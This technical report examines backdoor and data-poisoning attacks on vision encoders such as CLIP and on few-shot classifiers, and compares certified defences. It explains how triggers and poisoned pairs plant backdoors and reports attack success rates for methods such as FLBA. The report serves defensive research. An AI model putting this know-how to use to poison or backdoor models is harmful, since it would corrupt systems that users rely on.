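CLIP's training pulls each image's vector towards its caption's vector. If an attacker adds image-text pairs in which every image carries the same small pattern and every caption describes the same unrelated object, the encoder learns to associate the pattern with that object. Researchers call the pattern a trigger and the learned association a backdoor. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes attacks that poison only a small subset of the pairs, and adds that users typically keep CLIP frozen, so later training does not disturb the backdoor.

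An attacker can also change the weights of a finished model and pass it on. According to *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the altered encoder behaves normally on clean images but maps any image with the trigger into the cluster of a class the attacker chose.

Suppose all 25 photographs in the bird task are unpoisoned, but the query is a sparrow with a trigger that moves its vector into the middle of the finches. FCert labels it "finch". If all five finches are closer to the query than the other twenty photographs, the certified size is 2 per class, the largest possible. The proof is still valid, because changing up to two photographs per species cannot alter the label, but the label is wrong. A backdoor that places the query deep inside the wrong class makes the certified size larger.

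Triggers in the support photographs cause no such problem. FCert's proof allows any distance to an altered sample, so a support photograph with a trigger counts as one alteration, whatever the encoder does with it.

### How far an attack on the encoder can reach

Wang and colleagues assume that a trusted company trained and released the encoder. They argue that the known attacks on pretraining data pose little threat. Targeted attacks move the vectors of only a few chosen inputs, which hardly affects accuracy over many queries. Untargeted attacks do general damage, but the one they cite requires control of the entire pretraining dataset. They leave certification with a compromised encoder to future work.

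This is a good argument about unaltered queries. Users also measure accuracy with the encoder they have, so general damage to it would show up as poor results on clean test images. But a backdoor can affect many images with only a small share of poisoned data, because one trigger can make the encoder misplace any image that carries it. The 2025 attack based on concept confusion, for example, needed to poison at most 1% of the training data.

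Clean support data do not protect the user against a backdoored encoder. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes two test set-ups in which the attacker plants the backdoor while training the encoder on CIFAR-10. The user then trains a classifier on clean pictures of house numbers in one set-up and traffic signs in the other, so the user's data contain no poisoned samples for a defence to remove.

The evidence does not show that anyone has planted a backdoor in the official CLIP or DINOv2. Poisoning even a small share of a huge dataset would take many images, since 0.1% of CLIP's 400 million pairs is 400,000. Downloading from the official source protects a user against weights that someone altered later, but not against poisoned training data, which is a risk because OpenAI collected CLIP's pairs from the internet.

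### Comparing encoders

Chen and colleagues propose a defence that compares a suspect encoder with trusted ones. They train a network on clean images to score how well the suspect encoder's vector for an image fits the trusted encoders' vectors for the same image. A poor fit suggests a trigger. A second version of the network tries to correct the vector. They tested the defence against more than ten attacks.

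They also prove that a good enough score will rarely confuse matching vectors with mismatched ones. But the mismatched vectors in the proof come from other images picked at random, while an attacker chooses where the encoder maps the triggered images. The result therefore gives no certificate for a particular query.

A user who has a trusted encoder could also use its vectors in FCert directly. A user who has two encoders and cannot tell which is clean could run FCert on both and accept a label only if both runs return it. As long as one encoder is clean, the accepted label is the one that encoder gives, and the smaller of the two certified sizes applies to it. This scheme is not a published defence, and it fails if both encoders learned the same backdoor from the same web images.

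In *Learning a robust foundation model against clean-label data poisoning attacks*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) instead pretrain the encoder to reduce how far an attacker can move an image's features and to push the classes apart. They report that this made clean-label poisoning much less successful in later tasks. Wider gaps between classes should also enlarge FCert's certificates, but this training gives no proven limit on how far a feature vector can move.

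### Backdoors planted through the support set

Even if the encoder has not been tampered with, an attacker can try to plant a backdoor through the support samples. The attacker alters these samples so that the classifier learns to link a trigger to a target class, then adds the trigger to a query. Queries without the trigger get their usual labels, so the user may not notice the attack.

Wang and colleagues say that FCert is designed for attacks on the training data, not for backdoor attacks, which also alter the query. But it still blocks part of a backdoor attack. The user computes the certificate for the query as it arrives, trigger included. If the certified size is at least the number of altered support samples, the clean support set would have given the triggered query the same label. The trigger can then affect the label only by changing the query's own feature vector.

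*Does Few-Shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tests how well such attacks work without a certified defence. The tasks are 5-way 5-shot on MiniImageNet, and the attacker knows the small ResNet-12 encoder but cannot alter it. Baseline++ trains a new final layer on the support set, MAML adjusts a network whose starting weights suit quick learning, and ProtoNet is the prototype classifier. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (the percentage of triggered queries that get the target label), followed by the accuracy on clean queries.

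| Attack | Labels of poisoned samples | Baseline++ | MAML | ProtoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.2 / 71.4 | 18.1 / 65.2 | 17.3 / 69.9 |
| BadNet | Wrong | 36.2 / 64.4 | 50.4 / 53.6 | 20.6 / 49.9 |
| Blended | Wrong | 52.3 / 62.9 | 65.6 / 54.3 | 21.1 / 50.5 |
| Refool | Wrong | 69.8 / 65.3 | 50.4 / 54.1 | 17.1 / 51.1 |
| WaNet | Wrong | 59.7 / 46.2 | 44.0 / 54.0 | 20.7 / 26.3 |
| Label-Consistent | Correct | 14.5 / 55.1 | 26.4 / 62.3 | – |
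| TUAP | Correct | 34.8 / 64.9 | 77.1 / 58.6 | – |
| HTBA | Correct | 26.8 / 59.3 | 21.7 / 56.5 | – |
| FLBA (their own) | Correct | 89.1 / 65.5 | 81.2 / 63.6 | 60.1 / 61.6 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the older methods' weak results to the lack of data. The classifier does not learn the trigger from a few poisoned samples, and it forgets the real classes when there are more. Poisoning is also easier to spot, because one mislabelled image per class is 20% of the support set.

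Their claim that the older methods fail is too strong for classifiers that train on the support set, because on MAML, TUAP came within about four percentage points of their own attack. The claim holds for prototypes, where the older attacks succeeded about as often as guessing would, although they lowered clean accuracy by roughly 19 to 44 points.

FLBA uses a trigger whose features differ strongly from those of ordinary images, and hides its influence in faint changes to correctly labelled support samples. It reached 77.1% success even in 1-shot tasks. Its success on Baseline++ stayed above 80% after the user trained the classifier further on the clean originals of the support set.

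FCert cannot certify anything against this attack, because FLBA alters every support sample and FCert needs most of them to be clean. The variant of LeFCert that caps the size of each change can cover a fully altered support set, but only if the changes are much smaller than FLBA's. FLBA may change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels, which on an 84 by 84 pixel image allows a total change of length 4.6, about 46 times the cap that Lai and colleagues used. These figures do not show how well FLBA would do if it altered only one or two samples per class.

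### A certificate for both sides

Wang and colleagues suggest combining FCert with a certified defence against perturbed queries, but do not work out how. The derivation below is this report's own, not a published result.

Suppose the attacker can move the query's feature vector from $q$ to $q'$ by at most $s$. By the triangle inequality, the distance to any support vector $z$ satisfies

$$\big|\,\lVert q'-z\rVert - \lVert q-z\rVert\,\big| \le \lVert q'-q\rVert \le s$$

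Every honest distance therefore changes by at most $s$. The same is true of the value at each position in the sorted list, and of the average over any window. The upper bound for the predicted class can rise by at most $s$, and the lower bound for a rival can fall by at most $s$. Under a per-class budget of $T$, the label is safe if

$$\min_{c\ne\hat y}\underline R^{c}(T) - \overline R^{\hat y}(T) > 2s$$

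Under a total budget, the gap $\underline R^{c}(T-t) - \overline R^{\hat y}(t)$ must exceed $2s$ for every rival $c$ and every split $t$ from 0 to $T$.

The condition needs plain Euclidean distances, whereas FCert squares them by default. With five samples and $m = 2$, each bound is a single squared distance, so the user can take its square root. If FCert averages several distances, the user has to switch to plain distances before averaging.

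If the distances in the earlier worked example with five samples per class are Euclidean, the query can tolerate the following shifts.

| Altered support samples | Gap, per-class budget | Shift must be below | Gap, total budget | Shift must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −0.05 | No certificate | 0.15 | 0.075 |

Randomised smoothing can supply the limit $s$. With noise of $\sigma = 1$ and a query perturbation of length at most 0.1, the Lipschitz constant gives $s \approx 0.08$. This is small enough for one altered sample per class but slightly too large for two altered samples in total.

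The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the query lies directly between a sample of its own class and one of the rival class. In the earlier example with cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, if samples from different classes also have a similarity of 0.5, a small shift of size $s$ narrows the gap between the query's distances to one sample of each class by only about $1.2s$.

The certificate also works when the user sees only the altered query and the altered support set, because both limits are symmetric. It gives some protection against a compromised encoder too, because the smoothing bound holds for any encoder that outputs unit-length vectors, however the attacker trained it. A faint enough trigger therefore cannot move the smoothed vector by more than $s$. The certificate does not correct an encoder that also misplaces clean images.

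The certificate's main weakness is that it covers only small triggers. Liu and colleagues used a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which contains 768 colour values. Changing each value by half its range produces a perturbation of length 14, for which $s$ would be about 11. The largest possible distance is 2, so the certificate is useless against such a patch.

Sampling error increases the required gap. With 1,000 noisy copies of the query, its averaged vector can be off by up to 0.149 at 99.9% confidence, so the gap has to exceed $2(s + 0.149)$, or 0.46, which is larger than any gap in the table. With 100,000 copies the requirement falls to 0.19, just below the gap of 0.20 for one altered sample per class. Processing that many copies takes about a minute and a half per query at the speed Lai and colleagues seem to have reached on tieredImageNet without denoising. The support samples do not need smoothing,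 so the encoder processes each only once.

### Certified defences built for backdoors

Other certified defences against backdoors add noise to the training data as well as to the query. RAB, a 2023 method by Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set, and its guarantee holds when the combined size of all the attacker's changes is below a limit. BagFlip, from 2022, trains voters on random subsamples and randomly flips pixel values and labels, which suits defence against an attacker who can alter only a limited number of values in each image.

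*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines these approaches. It sets separate limits on how many training samples the attacker can alter, how much each sample can change, how much its label can change, and how much the query can change. Each voter trains on a noisy random subsample and classifies a noisy copy of the query.

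An attack changes the probability distribution of the data the voters receive. An f-divergence measures how different two distributions are. Limiting the divergence between the distributions with and without the attack also limits how far the vote shares can move. Rose and Oprea compute such limits separately for the subsampling and for each kind of noise, then combine them, so a new combination of attacker and noise does not need a new proof by hand.

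The simplest case uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose each voter draws $M$ of the $n$ training samples with replacement, the attacker alters $T$ of them by at most $r_s$ each and the query by at most $r_q$, and the noise is Gaussian. The total variation is then at most

$$\tau = \sum_{j=0}^{M} P(j)\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{j\,r_s^2 + r_q^2}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right]$$

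where $P(j)$ is the probability that a voter draws altered samples $j$ times. The winner's vote share can fall by at most $\tau$ and the runner-up's can rise by at most $\tau$, so a lead of more than $2\tau$ is safe. If the attacker can replace samples completely and cannot touch the query, this becomes the earlier condition for bagging. The framework also allows other divergences that give tighter certificates.

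Rose and Oprea tested their method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a two-class version of each, using 10,000 voters for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In the test on handwritten 1s and 7s, they allowed changes of length 1 to both the poisoned training images and the query. RAB's certified accuracy became trivial once more than 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, while theirs stayed above 45% at 2%. Subsampling explains the difference, because each of their voters is trained on only a few of the poisoned images, while RAB's classifier is trained on all of them.

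That is a clear improvement on RAB, but the guarantee is still weak, because a program that labels every image "1" is right about half the time on this task and no attacker can change its answers. In the MNIST tests without a query trigger, limiting the size of each change to 1 made the certificate much stronger, but at a limit of 2 the certificate was nearly the same as for unrestricted replacement. Label noise helped only in the two-class tasks.

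Few-shot tasks are not among these experiments, although the proof does not depend on the size of the training set or the type of voter. In the bird task, with five draws per voter and one replaced photograph, the total-variation bound requires these leads:

| Change to the query, relative to the noise $\sigma$ | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| None | 37 points |
| $0.1\sigma$ | 43 points |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 69 points |

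The largest possible lead with these settings is 59 points, so this bound cannot certify a prediction against a query change of $0.5\sigma$. It also cannot certify against one replaced photograph in every species, even with an unaltered query, because that would need a lead of 134 points. The combined certificate based on FCert can cover that case, as the worked example shows.
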